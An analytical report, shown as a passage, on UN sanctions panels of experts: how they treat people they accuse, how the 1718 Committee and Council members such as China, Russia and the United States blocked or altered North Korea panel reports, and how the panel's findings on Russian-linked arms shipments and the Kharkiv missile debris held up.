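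The evidence on looting was much stronger. The Court concluded that Ugandan officers and soldiers, including some of the most senior, had taken part in looting and exploiting the Congo's resources, and that Uganda was responsible. But it found no credible evidence that the Ugandan government had a policy of exploiting those resources or had sent in its army to gain access to them.

Ricart complained that the Court had accepted the panel's findings without seriously assessing them, and quoted the judges calling both the Porter report and the panel's reports "sufficient and convincing evidence". The quotation leaves out an important condition, which is that the Court accepted the reports only "to the extent that they have later proved to be probative", meaning valuable as proof. In its detailed findings, the Court cited the Porter Commission throughout. Uganda had accepted that commission's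 report, and the commission had judicial powers that the panel lacked.

Uganda created the Porter Commission in May 2001, a month after the panel's first report, to investigate the allegations about exploitation of the Congo. The panel's accusations helped produce an inquiry with judicial powers to question Ugandan officers, and the inquiry's results helped persuade the Court.

The International Court of Justice (2022) applied a lower standard of proof in setting compensation than it had in deciding whether Uganda was at fault, and held that it must take account of investigative reports, particularly those from UN bodies. It ordered Uganda to pay $325 million in five yearly instalments, the last due in September 2026, as Ventura sets out in *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*.

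### Fairness to the accused

A panel's finding can harm someone long before any court or committee considers the case. The Congo panel reported that some banks closed customers' accounts after it told them the account holders had been implicated in illegal activities. No designation had required the banks to do this.

Ricart argues that when a panel publicly names a person, it comes close to bringing a criminal charge, because of the stigma and because the panel may recommend a travel ban or an asset freeze. Ricart criticizes the Congo panel for offering a right of reply far too late, after it had published the names, and for having the same experts make the accusations and hear the replies. Ricart wants panels to have at least two independent sources that others can verify, hear the accused before publication, attach their documents and never base a public accusation on confidential information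 alone. Ricart also wants a separate body to review disputed findings.

The comparison with a criminal charge goes too far, since a panel cannot punish anyone and the Council can ignore its advice. The complaint about timing is much harder to answer, because a correction a year later does little to help a company that has lost its bank account.

*Playing Fair With Sanctions* (PassBlue, 2018), by the former UN sanctions investigator Enrico Carisch, describes similar faults in later reports. The Yemen panel wrote that it had no evidence of who had supplied the missiles that Houthi fighters fired into Saudi Arabia, but in the next paragraph it found Iran in breach of the sanctions. The panel relied on a clause requiring states to take "necessary measures" to prevent the supply of weapons. According to Carisch, nobody had used that clause in 20 years to accuse a government of negligence.

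The two paragraphs can both be true, since Iran could have failed to stop an export even if nobody knew who had arranged it. But the finding then depended on a disputed reading of the clause, and a reader might well have thought the panel had traced the missiles to the Iranian government. Russia vetoed a British draft resolution that repeated the finding, although eleven Council members supported it.

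Carisch wants panels to look for evidence that favours the accused and publish it, along with the substance of each reply and the conditions under which the person gave it. This would have shown readers which of the Congo companies had admitted something and which had shown that the panel was wrong.

People on sanctions lists have gained somewhat better protection over the years. Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the UN listed in October 2001, won a case in the European Court of Justice in 2008 over how the European Union had applied his designation. The next year, the Council created an Ombudsperson to review requests for removal from its counter-terrorism list. Biersteker and van den Herik explain that people on the other lists, including North Korea's, had to go through an administrative office that passed their requests to the committee. The Council strengthened that office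 in July 2024, but they argue that its procedures still fall short. Their criticism concerns designations. Neither office offers a remedy to someone whom a panel has named but no committee has listed, because there is no listing to remove.

The Congo panel argued in its defence that it had none of a government's legal powers and depended on people who chose to talk to it. This is a good reason not to expect its inquiry to work like a trial. A panel cannot force a hostile witness to appear for cross-examination, and if it had to reveal every informant to the accused, people would soon stop informing. Requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt would also favour whoever hid the evidence best, since the panel could not order them to produce it.

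Panels could still meet some of the critics' demands without subpoena power. They could write to a company before publication, print its answer and state which parts of a finding are inference. The best reason for not contacting a company first is that a warning might prompt a smuggler to move money before a committee can freeze it. Carisch accepts this and would let panels take precautions when they offer a right of reply. This risk is a much weaker reason for not writing to a mining company, whose offices, staff and concession are harder to move.

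## What the sanctions committee does with a report

A panel of experts decides what its report contains but cannot publish it on its own. The North Korea panel sent each report to the 1718 Committee, which discussed it in private, and then to the Security Council. The public could read the report only if no committee member objected. A government that disliked a passage therefore had several chances to block it.

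### From draft to publication

The experts had to agree on the text before anyone else saw it. A former coordinator of the panel, who left in April 2023, explained in 38 North's *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* (2024) that the panel could publish only what all its members accepted. A single expert could therefore keep an investigation out of a report. According to Kapoor, panels have sometimes argued over whether a large majority should be enough.

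The committee then had about a month to discuss the report before it went to the full Council. In 2018 it received the midterm report in early August, and the Council had asked the panel to submit it to the full Council by 7 September. Committee members could suggest changes, but according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2012), several Council members insisted that they could not make any because the report belonged to the panel. One of Kapoor's interviewees agreed, but added that a panel may decide to adjust its text under outside pressure. A specialist Kapoor consulted called such pressure "common", particularly from the permanent members.

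The committee makes many decisions, including whether to release a report, through a written "no-objection procedure". It circulates a proposal with a deadline, and the proposal passes without a vote if no member objects in time. Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 Democratic People's Republic of Korea Sanctions Committee* (2018) gives the deadline as five working days, or usually no fewer than two in urgent cases.

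A member that is not ready to agree can place a hold, which suspends the decision. A hold normally lasts up to six months, and the member can ask for three more months in "extraordinary circumstances". Nine months is most of a panel's one-year mandate, so the experts who recommended adding a company to the sanctions list could be near the end of their contracts by the time the committee decides. Because the committee works by consensus, a member can also defeat the proposal by objecting.

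Only Council members have these powers, so China and Russia, as permanent members, always have them. In 2012 the experts on the Congo accused Rwanda of supporting the M23 rebels. Rwanda rejected the accusation but could not keep the report from the public because it had no Council seat at the time.

### China and the 2011 report

China had already delayed the North Korea panel's May 2010 report for almost six months. In it, the experts raised concerns that North Korea was supplying nuclear and missile technology to Iran, Syria and Myanmar. When the committee asked for objections in November, China kept silent. In *China stops blocking harsh North Korea report*, a Reuters story carried by the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP, diplomats suggested that China's priority was now to stop a report on Sudan, whose experts had found Chinese bullets at sites where peacekeepers had been attacked in Darfur.

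The next dispute began within weeks. On 27 January 2011 the panel gave the committee a special report on North Korea's uranium enrichment, based partly on conversations with Siegfried Hecker, an American nuclear scientist who had seen about 2,000 centrifuges there. The experts concluded that the country almost certainly had other, undisclosed sites. Charbonneau reports in *China blocks U.N. report on N.Korea nuclear breaches* that China told Council members it would block both the report's publication and its transfer to the full Council. Western diplomats found this odd, because a Chinese expert had helped write it.

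The panel's main annual report followed in mid-May. The experts wrote that they suspected North Korea and Iran of exchanging ballistic missile parts on regular flights of Air Koryo and Iran Air, with "trans-shipment through a neighboring third country", as quoted by China Digital Times. They did not name the country, but several diplomats told reporters it was China.

When the Council discussed the report on 17 May, many members wanted it published as soon as possible. China's ambassador, Li Baodong, told reporters afterwards that Beijing was "still studying that report" (Lederer 2011, *China blocks release of UN report on NKorea*, Associated Press). China's foreign ministry would not discuss the allegation that day but called the country "earnest and responsible" in carrying out Council resolutions, VOA (2011) reported. The next day an assistant foreign minister, Hu Zhengyue, denied that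 banned missile parts passed through China.

China had first asked for more time, but that request became much harder to defend after a year. By June 2012 it was arguing instead that the panel should keep to its mandate and that its sources must be credible. Other committee members replied that every UN member pays for the panel's work and is entitled to see its recommendations. The Council had renewed the panel in the meantime, but the UN never published the 2011 report.

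The objection about sources had some merit, since the panel itself presented the flights as a suspicion. That justified labeling the passage clearly and printing China's denial next to it, but not withholding the whole report, including the material unrelated to China.

China blocked the report's release as an official UN document, which a government could have cited to its own banks and customs officers without relying on a leak. Reporters had the text within days anyway, and the NCNK's *UN Panel of Experts DPRK 2011 Report* (2011) page still offers a copy.

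Russia similarly blocked the release of the Iran panel's report on Iranian arms shipments to Syria a month later. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Pankin, said that "unverified or politicized information" should not help promote initiatives in the Council or the committee, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Blocks Release of Iran Report* (2011).

### The altered report of 2018

The North Korea panel's midterm report of August 2018 described alleged sanctions breaches by Russians. The report was confidential, but parts of it soon leaked. Russia objected in the committee to some of the content and to the leaks, which it asked the UN Secretariat to investigate. Its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, repeated both complaints to the press on 30 August.

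The panel then accepted some of Russia's amendments and sent the new version to the Council. The United States blocked its wider release by objecting during the two-day no-objection period, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK/Non-proliferation Briefing* (2018). On 13 September the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, accused Russia of covering up its own violations. Lederer (2018) reports in *US accuses Russia of altering North Korea sanctions report* that she also blamed the experts for "caving to Russian pressure" and called the change "a stain" on their work. She wanted the panel to release the original.

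Haley, who held the Council's presidency that month, argued about it with Nebenzia in public on 17 September, as recorded verbatim in the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation/Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2018). Haley said that evidence of Russian violations had disappeared from the open section of the report. She said Russia had apparently threatened to prevent the report's release unless the panel removed the evidence, and the panel had given in. This, she said, left the United States "no choice" but to stop a report she called tainted.

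Nebenzia denied putting pressure on anyone. He said the first draft had not been objective, and that Russia had answered the panel's questions but the experts had left its answers out. He said the committee's rules allowed governments to comment on a report, and called changing one "a perfectly normal practice". He added that all the experts, including the American, had signed the new version, and that the American delegation had agreed to a compromise but backed out the next day. In his view, the United States was now pressing the panel to change an independent decision.

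The two accounts nearly agree on the central fact. Nebenzia called it a lie that Russia had removed the section about a Russian company's violations, but he said the section now appeared in a confidential appendix. Readers of the published version would therefore not have seen it, which was Haley's complaint. If the panel had ignored Russia's answers, Russia had a fair grievance under the right of reply. Hiding the allegation did not address that grievance, but printing Russia's answers beside the allegation would have.

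The signatures do not prove much either. If Haley was right about the threat, the experts had to choose between an altered report and no published report, so it would not be surprising if they all agreed to the altered version.

They also disagreed about the *Patriot*, a Russian tanker. Haley said it had been caught on camera in April passing fuel to a ship on the UN sanctions list. Nebenzia replied that the panel had cleared the *Patriot* of any violation in its original draft. Outsiders could not check his claim because neither version of the report had been published.

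Most of the other members who spoke defended the panel's independence. Sweden called it "never acceptable" for states to try to influence the experts' findings, and Poland said that established facts should not be negotiable. Kazakhstan said governments were free to disagree about a report and asked for full proof of its facts and statistics. Côte d'Ivoire said the main obstacle was a dispute over how to count North Korea's imports of refined oil, so the passages about Russians may not have been the only problem.

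The United States also blocked publication of a report, as China had in 2011, but for the opposite reason. Both episodes show that the committee's inability to edit reports matters little, because a member that can block publication can offer to allow it in return for changes. China's 2024 proposal that the committee endorse reports before their release would have formalized some of this control.

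The deadlock did not last into the next cycle. The panel sent its following report to the committee's chair on 1 February 2019. The Russian, Chinese and American experts all signed it, and the UN published it in March.

### Why recommendations seldom became designations

One case shows how a listing recommended by the panel could lead to wider sanctions. After Panama seized the *Chong Chon Gang* and its hidden weapons in July 2013, the panel found that a North Korean company, Ocean Maritime Management, controlled the ship. It recommended listing the company, and the committee did so in July 2014, as the panel's then coordinator told a congressional subcommittee (Griffiths (2019), in *Written Statement*). In March 2016, two years and eight months after the seizure, the Council treated about 30 more ships as the company's assets and barred them from foreign ports.

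This is the clearest documented case of the committee adding a name on the panel's recommendation. The sanctions list kept growing briefly after 2014, but mostly through a different process. The coordinator who left in 2023 wrote that since 2017 the committee had taken no concrete action on any of the panel's recommendations for implementing the sanctions.

| Date | Added to the list | How |
|---|---|---|
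| 2 June 2017 | 14 people, 4 entities | Council resolution 2356 |
| 5 August 2017 | 9 people, 4 entities | Council resolution 2371 |
| 11 September 2017 | 1 person, 3 entities | Council resolution 2375 |
| 10 October 2017 | 4 ships | Committee decision |
| 22 December 2017 | 16 people, 1 entity | Council resolution 2397 |
| 28 December 2017 | 4 ships | Committee decision |
| 30 March 2018 | 1 person, 21 entities, 27 ships | Committee decision, on an American proposal |

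In 2017 the Council itself named all 40 people and 12 entities (companies, agencies or other organisations). Some of these names may have come from the panel's files, but it took a missile launch or a nuclear test for the Council to list them in its resolutions. The committee's own decisions that year added only ships.

The committee could work fast when everyone agreed. In March 2018 it accepted 49 names the day after the United States submitted them, according to NK News. The list then had 80 people and 75 entities. Sanctions Intel's *UN DPRK (North Korea) Sanctions Committee (Resolution 1718)* (2026), a private tracker and not an official count, still gave the same totals in June 2026.

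Former panel members mostly blame politics. The coordinator who left in 2023 wrote that committee members always repeated their governments' positions in the Council. Russia and China had shown no interest in enforcing the sanctions since at least 2019, while the United States, Britain and France wanted to tighten them. Because the committee needed consensus, "literally nothing" had happened at the UN in response to the panel's reports. The timing of Russia and China's push to ease the sanctions is consistent with this explanation. The Moscow Times' *US Accuses Russia of Covering Up Breaches of NKorea Sanctions* (2018) reported that they suggested the Council discuss easing them after Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un met in June 2018. A government that wants fewer sanctions has little reason to approve new names.

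A proposed listing may also target a committee member's own citizen or company. Haley said that Russia had consistently blocked the listing of the *Patriot* and other ships. She also accused it of refusing to expel a North Korean agent in Moscow whom the Council had already sanctioned, and of fighting to let him keep his bank account. Nebenzia said that Russia had asked the United States for evidence about the man four months earlier and was still waiting. Such a request may be sincere, but it is easy to make and can delay action until the member accepts the answer.

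Some potential cases never reached the committee. The former coordinator wrote that Russian and Chinese experts kept some of the best material out of reports, and that governments then became less willing to share intelligence with the panel. This would have left the panel with fewer cases strong enough to recommend.

The panels may deserve part of the blame. Kapoor notes complaints that some panels' recommendations were too vague to act on. Vagueness explains little about North Korea, where a ship's name and identity number leave little doubt about what the committee should list.

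### What reports achieved outside the committee

Governments can act on a panel's findings without waiting for the committee. When the European Union sanctioned Park Young Han in January 2018, its published reasons included the panel's conclusion that his company, Beijing New Technology, was a front for KOMID, North Korea's main arms dealer. The committee had listed KOMID itself in 2009.

The best evidence on prosecutions comes from other panels. In 2006 a Dutch court convicted Guus Kouwenhoven, a timber trader and arms dealer, of breaking a UN arms embargo. The campaign group Global Witness said a panel's report, among other sources, had led directly to the investigation. The appeal court that ruled on the case in 2017 noted that the Sierra Leone panel had mentioned him in its report of December 2000. Kapoor also cites a successful Belgian prosecution that relied on panel reports.

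Reports have also led donors to withhold aid. The United States, Britain, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Union suspended aid to Rwanda after the 2012 report on its role in the Congo. The suspensions probably hurt Rwanda more than designating a few officers would have, and they did not require the committee's agreement.

It is harder to credit the North Korea panel with seizures. Its 2019 report described banned goods that governments had seized after the world's largest container line unknowingly carried them, and experts inspected ships that governments had detained for carrying coal. In those examples, governments acted first, and the panel used what they had seized as evidence. A report might help a customs officer recognise a later shipment, but showing this would require a case in which an officer had used one.

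Claims about better enforcement by governments have the same weakness. The former coordinator credits the reports with improving customs and export controls in many countries, and Crisis Group, which counts twenty reports in fifteen years, writes that many UN members used them. Neither gives a figure for the improvement. The available figures are discouraging. By August 2018, 110 of the UN's 193 members had told the Council how they were carrying out the sanctions of March 2016, and only 60 had done so for those of December 2017. In 2016 the panel reported that governments had left about 40% of its requests unanswered. These figures don't measure enforcement directly, since a country can tighten its customs checks without telling the UN.

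Banks and insurers had a more direct reason to read the reports, since a customer who turned out to be smuggling for North Korea could cost them a lot. The former coordinator wrote that the commercial world was "eager to take action on every detail" and that banks, insurers and compliance departments used the names of ships, companies and people, along with bank account and contact details. But the coordinator called these actions "largely unseen" and gave no count of closed accounts or cancelled policies.

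Griffiths, who held the same post in 2019, was much less impressed. He told the subcommittee that most commodity traders, banks and insurers did not account for stolen ship identities or false AIS signals, and that their checks fell "extremely short". Insurers did not even follow the AIS signals of the ships they covered.

The two coordinators may both be right, because they describe different kinds of checks. A bank can take a name from a panel report and search its customer list in minutes, but catching a disguised ship like the *Yuk Tung* requires studying position records, which costs money.

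In 2019 the panel made recommendations to close this gap. It asked governments to consider requiring insurers to screen ships' AIS histories and to add an "AIS switch-off" clause to contracts for ships working in risky waters. It also asked the countries that register ships to monitor those ships' AIS signals, and to tell the committee and the panel when they removed a ship from their registries. Without that notice, the next registry, insurer or port had to discover the problem for itself.

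## Independence and the charge of bias

Banks and customs officers who used the North Korea panel's reports could rarely check the evidence themselves, so they had to trust the experts. Russia said the panel did not deserve that trust because it served governments hostile to North Korea. A panel can lack independence in several ways. The UN might choose experts fairly but let a government edit their reports, or it might prevent such editing but leave the experts relying on one group of states for nearly all their information.

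| Where independence can fail | Who has the power | What happened on the North Korea panel |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The Secretariat proposes names, and any committee member can object | All five permanent members had a national on the panel |
| Pay and renewal | The UN pays, but committee members can block a new appointment | A dispute over a British expert delayed the panel's work in 2023 |
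| Information | Whoever holds it, mostly governments and companies | Western states supplied a lot, while Russia and China offered nothing |
| Text | Fellow experts, and committee members who can block publication | Russian and Chinese experts kept material out, and the panel altered its 2018 report after Russia objected |
| Personal safety | Governments and armed groups in the places experts visit | The experts worked from New York and could not enter North Korea |

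### Who picks the experts

The Secretariat does most of the recruiting. It keeps a roster of candidates, asks governments for nominations and advertises the posts, according to Kapoor. The advertised requirements are typically ten years of relevant experience, three of them in the field, and the ability to write good reports in English. Officials interview candidates and send a draft list to the sanctions committee. Under the no-objection procedure, any committee member can reject a name without giving a reason. One of Kapoor's interviewees said the objections usually come from permanent members.

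Because members can object to a candidate without publicly explaining why, outsiders cannot tell whether a government doubted the candidate's qualifications or disliked something the candidate had written. Council members also "discreetly lobby" for their own nationals, and one interviewee called the panels "institutionalized cartels". When an expert resigns, the replacement regularly comes from the same country.

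By custom, each permanent member had a national among the North Korea panel's eight experts, as did Japan and South Korea, and the eighth seat went to someone from another country. Eric Penton-Voak, the British coordinator who left the panel in April 2023, complained in 38 North that diplomats and former senior officials from a fixed group of states filled the seats. He would have preferred trained investigators of any nationality.

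The panel's customary makeup gave Russia some grounds for complaint. Five of the eight experts came from the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, whose governments all wanted the sanctions enforced, and only two came from Russia and China. But the panel decided by consensus rather than by majority, so the Russian and Chinese experts could each block a passage. The majority had more influence over which cases the panel investigated than over what it published.

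An expert's nationality does not determine how they behave. Penton-Voak thought most of his colleagues set aside national interests. But the rules were little help when an expert did not. One of Kapoor's interviewees said experts may withdraw from cases involving their own country but do not have to.

### Contracts and renewal

As consultants, the experts get no paid leave or medical insurance, and auditors found that members of the same panel with comparable experience could receive different pay. The UN's regular budget funds most panels, but the monitoring team for the Taliban, Islamic State and Al-Qaida sanctions relies on a trust fund of voluntary government contributions.

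One-year contracts may protect experts from the Secretariat, but they make experts vulnerable to the Council, because an expert can be reappointed only if no committee member objects, including any whose companies the last report named. Gregory Johnsen, a former member of the Yemen panel, described his own case in a 2018 magazine article titled "Russia Got Me Fired From the U.N." Kapoor quotes Johnsen as saying that independence might suggest Council members have no say over the reports, but "that doesn't stop many" from trying to influence them.

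Something similar happened on the North Korea panel in 2023, when the United States, Britain and France clashed with Russia and China over the role of a British expert, evidently Penton-Voak. The clash delayed the panel's work. NK News' *Ex-UN expert says China, Russia sabotaging North Korea sanctions investigations* reported that he had to give up his post because of a disagreement over his role and later accused Russia and China of diluting the panel's reports. He therefore had a personal reason to be angry with them, though his criticism of the Secretariat is nearly as harsh. He wrote that it had done nothing to enforce the impartiality that experts' contracts require.

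### Threats to experts

Panel members are legally "experts on mission" under a 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities. Governments may not arrest them, seize their papers or prosecute them for what they say and do in their UN work. The Secretary-General can waive an expert's immunity if the immunity would obstruct justice. The convention does not protect experts from armed groups, and a government can ignore it.

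On 12 March 2017 attackers killed Michael Sharp, an American, and Zaida Catalán, a Swede, who were investigating violence in the Kasai region of the Democratic Republic of the Congo for the UN group of experts on that country. A UN board of inquiry concluded that militia members had murdered them, but according to Kapoor some observers considered this answer inadequate. In January 2022 a Congolese military court sentenced about 50 people to death for the killings, many of them in their absence, and gave an army colonel ten years in prison for disobeying orders.

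Two years before the murders, an expert told the High Level Review of United Nations Sanctions that panel members went to some of the most dangerous places in the world under "the worst" travel conditions of anyone the UN engaged. A panel that avoids such places because of the danger can't observe them itself and has to rely more on what governments tell it.

Tunisia's arrest of Moncef Kartas showed that immunity may give experts little protection against a state. Kartas, who held Tunisian and German nationality, investigated arms smuggling for the Libya panel. Police arrested him when he landed in Tunis on 26 March 2019, and the authorities accused him of spying. The UN said that he had immunity and asked for his release. Tunisia replied that the accusations had nothing to do with his UN work, although the evidence included a type of radio receiver that can track aircraft, which is useful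 for finding flights that break an arms embargo. A court released him on bail in May, after about eight weeks. Such an arrest may make other experts hesitate to visit a country, even if the state eventually backs down.

### Russia's case against the panel

Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, attacked the panel's work when he explained his country's veto in March 2024. His charge had four steps:

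1. The panel took its information from states hostile to North Korea.
2. It recycled newspaper headlines and analysed poor photographs.
3. It dwelt on trivial matters.
4. Its reports therefore had no value.

Russia's foreign ministry called the panel an "obedient tool" of North Korea's enemies, according to NK News' *Russia calls sanctions panel an ‘obedient tool’ of North Korea’s foes*.

The claim about hostile states is largely true. Penton-Voak accepted that the panel relied on Western information and wrote that many investigations began with intelligence that governments had edited to remove sensitive parts. But he said the panel checked this material itself and repeatedly asked Russia and China for information, which neither ever supplied. France likewise told the Council that every state was free to give the panel information.

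France's reply deals with the complaint that the panel shut Russia out. It is less convincing on whether the reports were balanced, because checking can confirm the tips a government shares but can't reveal the ones it withholds. Suppose smugglers break the sanctions 40 times in a year, 20 times with help from Russia or China and 20 times with help from elsewhere. Western governments tell the panel about 15 of the Russian and Chinese cases but only three of the others. Even if the panel checks all 18 and gets every one right, its report would link 83% of those cases to Russia or China, when the true share of all breaches is half.

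If the Russian and Chinese experts keep nine of those 15 cases out of the report, six of the nine cases left in it, or 67%, involve Russia or China. That share is closer to the truth, but the report has lost half of its accurate findings. A reader could reasonably trust the individual cases but should be wary of using them to judge which countries broke the sanctions most.

The United States had also given Russia some reason for suspicion. In the panel's early years, according to Kapoor, American officials reportedly briefed the experts on how best to do their work but left out the Russian and Chinese members. The experts were already arguing over whether to focus on documenting violations or act as a neutral source of information.

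The complaint about headlines and photographs fits some parts of the panel's work better than others. In its final report, the panel passed on estimates that cybertheft brought in half of North Korea's foreign income and paid for about 40% of its weapons programmes. 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024), a review of the report, attributes these figures to some UN member states, and readers had no way to check them. But in its investigation of the tanker *Yuk Tung*, for example, the panel gathered records from traders, banks and an insurer.

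The claim that the panel's subjects were trivial is the weakest part of the charge. Its reports devoted pages to luxury goods such as Kim Jong Un's limousines, but the Council, including Russia, had voted in 2006 to ban luxury exports to North Korea. The reports also covered missile tests and billions of dollars in suspected thefts.

Even if all three complaints were fair, they would not make the reports worthless, because a biased source can still supply genuine evidence, such as an invoice. Nebenzia relied on the panel in 2018, when he told the Council that the panel's original draft cleared the Russian tanker *Patriot*. According to Crisis Group, Council members broadly agreed until 2024 that the panel's work was a useful baseline for their discussions, despite growing arguments among the experts. In 2021, for example, the Chinese expert took the very unusual step of adding dissenting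 footnotes to a report.

The 38 North review more or less dismisses the charge of bias as a cover for Russia's arms imports from North Korea, saying that the panel "witnessed too much and had to be silenced". But Davenport notes that Russia had already raised concerns about the panel at its 2023 renewal and tried to narrow its work. That was in March, months before the shipments the panel later examined. Still, Russia voted for the panel that year and vetoed its renewal only after the experts had started to investigate Russia's own conduct.

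### The containers from Rajin

The panel's last report described in detail two Russian-linked cargo ships, the *Angara* and the *Maria*. Governments had told the experts that the *Angara* was a known ammunition carrier. It moved hundreds of 20-foot containers from Rajin in North Korea to Dunay in Russia's far east. According to the 38 North review, it delivered 300 containers from Rajin to a Russian naval facility at Konyushkovo Bay on 12 September 2023. The panel also published information suggesting that the cargo was explosive and that trains took it to a military supply site near the front in Ukraine.

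The evidence was strongest on the ships' movements. The experts had not seen any container opened, so they inferred the contents from the type of ship, how it was handled and where the cargo went. The review concluded that there was "no irrefutable direct evidence" of weapons but that the report came very close to showing a huge violation. An innocent explanation would require a lawful cargo that filled hundreds of containers and had a reason to go to a naval facility, but the Council had banned most of what North Korea sells.

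The panel's own wording was much more cautious. In a summary that a UN official read to the Security Council in June 2024, the panel said it "is investigating reports from Member States" about North Korean supplies of arms and munitions. The panel closed before it could make a finding on the allegation. The public record does not show whether the experts disagreed about it, but they all had to accept the text, so the summary may have gone only as far as the Russian expert would allow.

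Russia's replies were brief and did not address the ships. In October 2023 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that such reports were "as a rule, groundless, with no specifics", according to the Russian state news agency TASS. This description fit some early press reports, but not an annex that named a ship, two ports and a date. Nebenzia told the Council in June 2024 that Russia's cooperation with North Korea had always respected its international obligations.

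The most detailed later support for the panel's account came in May 2025 from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of 11 states that began monitoring the sanctions after the panel closed. The MSMT was less cautious than the panel and accused North Korea and Russia of "flagrant violations". It described a transport route that closely matches the panel's account. According to Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, the MSMT found that four Russian-flagged cargo ships had made at least 64 voyages from Rajin to Dunay and another Russian port since September 2023. Ukrainska Pravda's *North Korea supplied Russia with 9 million shells and 100 ballistic missiles* (2025) quotes the MSMT as saying that the munitions then went by rail to depots in south-western Russia.

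The match between the panel's findings and the MSMT's is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the MSMT's members include the United States, Japan and South Korea, which were among the states most likely to have informed the panel. If the same government gave both bodies the same intelligence, the second report adds little. But the MSMT also drew on two private research groups, Conflict Armament Research and the Open Source Centre, according to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster.

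Its figures for the amount of ammunition need more care than its account of the route. The MSMT estimated that Russian ships had delivered up to nine million rounds in 49 shipments between January and mid-December 2024, or about 184,000 per shipment. South Korea's government had earlier said that 10,000 containers could hold as many as five million shells, which is 500 each. At that rate, an average shipment would have needed 367 containers. If each ship instead carried 300, as the *Angara* did on 12 September 2023, the total would be:

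**49 shipments × 300 containers × 500 shells = 7.35 million shells**

If half the containers held something else, the total would be under 3.7 million. The MSMT also cited an open-source estimate of up to six million rounds, though not necessarily for the same months, so nine million is best read as an upper limit. The number does not affect the legal question, since even a single shell would break the arms embargo.

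Weapons found in Ukraine are better evidence of the cargo than another count of containers. Jonah Leff, the executive director of Conflict Armament Research, told the Council in June 2024 that he had seen North Korean weapons seized at the front in Ukraine. One was an artillery rocket made in 1977, which could have passed through several armies before it reached Ukraine. Leff said only that it might belong to a larger, recent consignment. South Korea said at the same meeting that it had identified North Korean 122-millimetre shells among the weapons Russia was using. Together with the voyages, this evidence makes it very likely that the panel was right about the cargo, even though it never saw inside a container.

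### The missile debris in Kharkiv

On 2 January 2024 a ballistic missile hit Kharkiv, Ukraine, during a Russian attack. Within days the regional prosecutor's office showed fragments to reporters and said that North Korea might have supplied the missile. Three panel members went to Ukraine in April to examine the debris. They sent the 1718 Committee a 32-page report on 25 April, five days before the panel's mandate expired.

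Reuters' *UN experts say North Korea missile landed in Ukraine's Kharkiv* (2024) quotes the main conclusions, which vary in strength:

- The debris "derives from a DPRK Hwasong-11 series missile", using the initials of North Korea's official name, and this broke the arms embargo.
- The experts found no evidence that Russia had made the missile.
- They "could not independently identify" where the launch took place or who carried it out. Ukrainian information about the missile's path pointed to Russian territory.
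- If Russian forces had controlled the missile there, this "would probably indicate procurement by nationals of the Russian Federation".

Others repeated the last point less cautiously. In June the American representative, Robert Wood, told the Council that the panel's work had helped to confirm that Russia had obtained the missile from North Korea. He mentioned the Ukrainian flight data but did not say that the experts had been unable to establish the launch site independently.

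Nebenzia called the report "a textbook example of a made-to-order document". He said that only three of the panel's seven remaining experts had travelled, and that they came from Britain, South Korea and Japan. He added that none was a ballistics specialist, that Ukraine had supplied the fragments, and that nothing in the report confirmed they were authentic. He also denied that it was a panel report. A diplomatic source had told TASS in April that the three experts covered finance, general issues and the nuclear programme, and that there was no such format as a report by individual experts.

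Russia had a point that the three experts' report lacked the panel's full authority, since the panel had seven members and worked by consensus. Nebenzia did not say whether the other four disagreed with the conclusion or had not taken part. The lack of consensus is not evidence about who built the missile.

Their qualifications matter more, because a finance expert is an odd person to send to identify a missile. Fortunately, others could repeat the measurements. A team from Conflict Armament Research had examined the debris in January, three months before the UN experts, and Leff gave the Council its reasons for calling the missile North Korean:

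- The tail section was 110 centimetres across, compared with 95 for the similar foreign missile the team used as a comparison.
- The devices that steer the missile by moving vanes in its exhaust had a different size, shape and construction from those on the other missile.
- A disc on the rocket motor had 20 evenly spaced bolts, as in North Korea's official photographs.
- Some parts carried Korean characters, and several bore the number 112.

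North Korea's Juche calendar counts 1912, the year of Kim Il Sung's birth, as year 1, so year 112 is 2023. A fifth of the electronic components with date marks came from 2023, which supports this reading.

The two examinations were separate, but both depended on debris collected by Ukraine, which was at war with Russia and had an obvious interest in the result. Nebenzia's best argument is his doubt about the debris's authenticity. But faking it would have required building a large rocket motor to match North Korean photographs and filling the wreckage with almost 300 components from 26 companies, before the attack or within days of it. The team later inspected three more missiles of the same type that had hit Kyiv and Zaporizhzhia.

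Company records provided a check from outside Ukraine. Conflict Armament Research asked manufacturers where they had sold the components, and one replied about a microprocessor that had gone to another UN member state in late 2017 and then on to North Korea. In May 2024, the US Defense Intelligence Agency also published a comparison of the debris with North Korean pictures. This adds less than the company records because it used the same kinds of images and came from a government that had already accused Russia.

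The identification of the missile is about as reliable as wreckage allows. The claim that Russian forces fired it rests partly on flight data from Ukraine, as the three experts admitted. But the missile struck a Ukrainian city that Russia was bombarding, and Nebenzia did not suggest who else might have launched it.

### Moving the work outside the UN

Penton-Voak thought Russia was wrong about the panel's honesty, but he did not want the Council to bring the panel back as it was. He complained about the consensus rule, the weak enforcement of impartiality, and computer systems too outdated for even basic analysis. He concluded that states hostile to the sanctions should not have a decisive say in monitoring them, and that the work would be better done outside the UN.

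His proposed body would hire investigators for their skill, from any country, and pay for good satellite imagery, databases and software. Its contracts would require members to be independent and probably to stay out of cases involving their own countries. It would publish on a regular schedule and issue extra reports when something happened, instead of holding cases until the next deadline. It would also assess and republish good work by journalists and research groups. He wanted to keep the right of reply, although he wrote that neither the accused nor the states helping them had answered the panel constructively during his time there.

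A replacement outside the UN would need expensive lawyers, because the panel's UN status had largely protected it from lawsuits by the people it named. Penton-Voak suggested placing the replacement within an existing international organisation for legal and administrative support. The 38 North review of the panel's final report proposed a network of private groups and supportive governments, but warned that it would have no legal authority and might receive less information from states.

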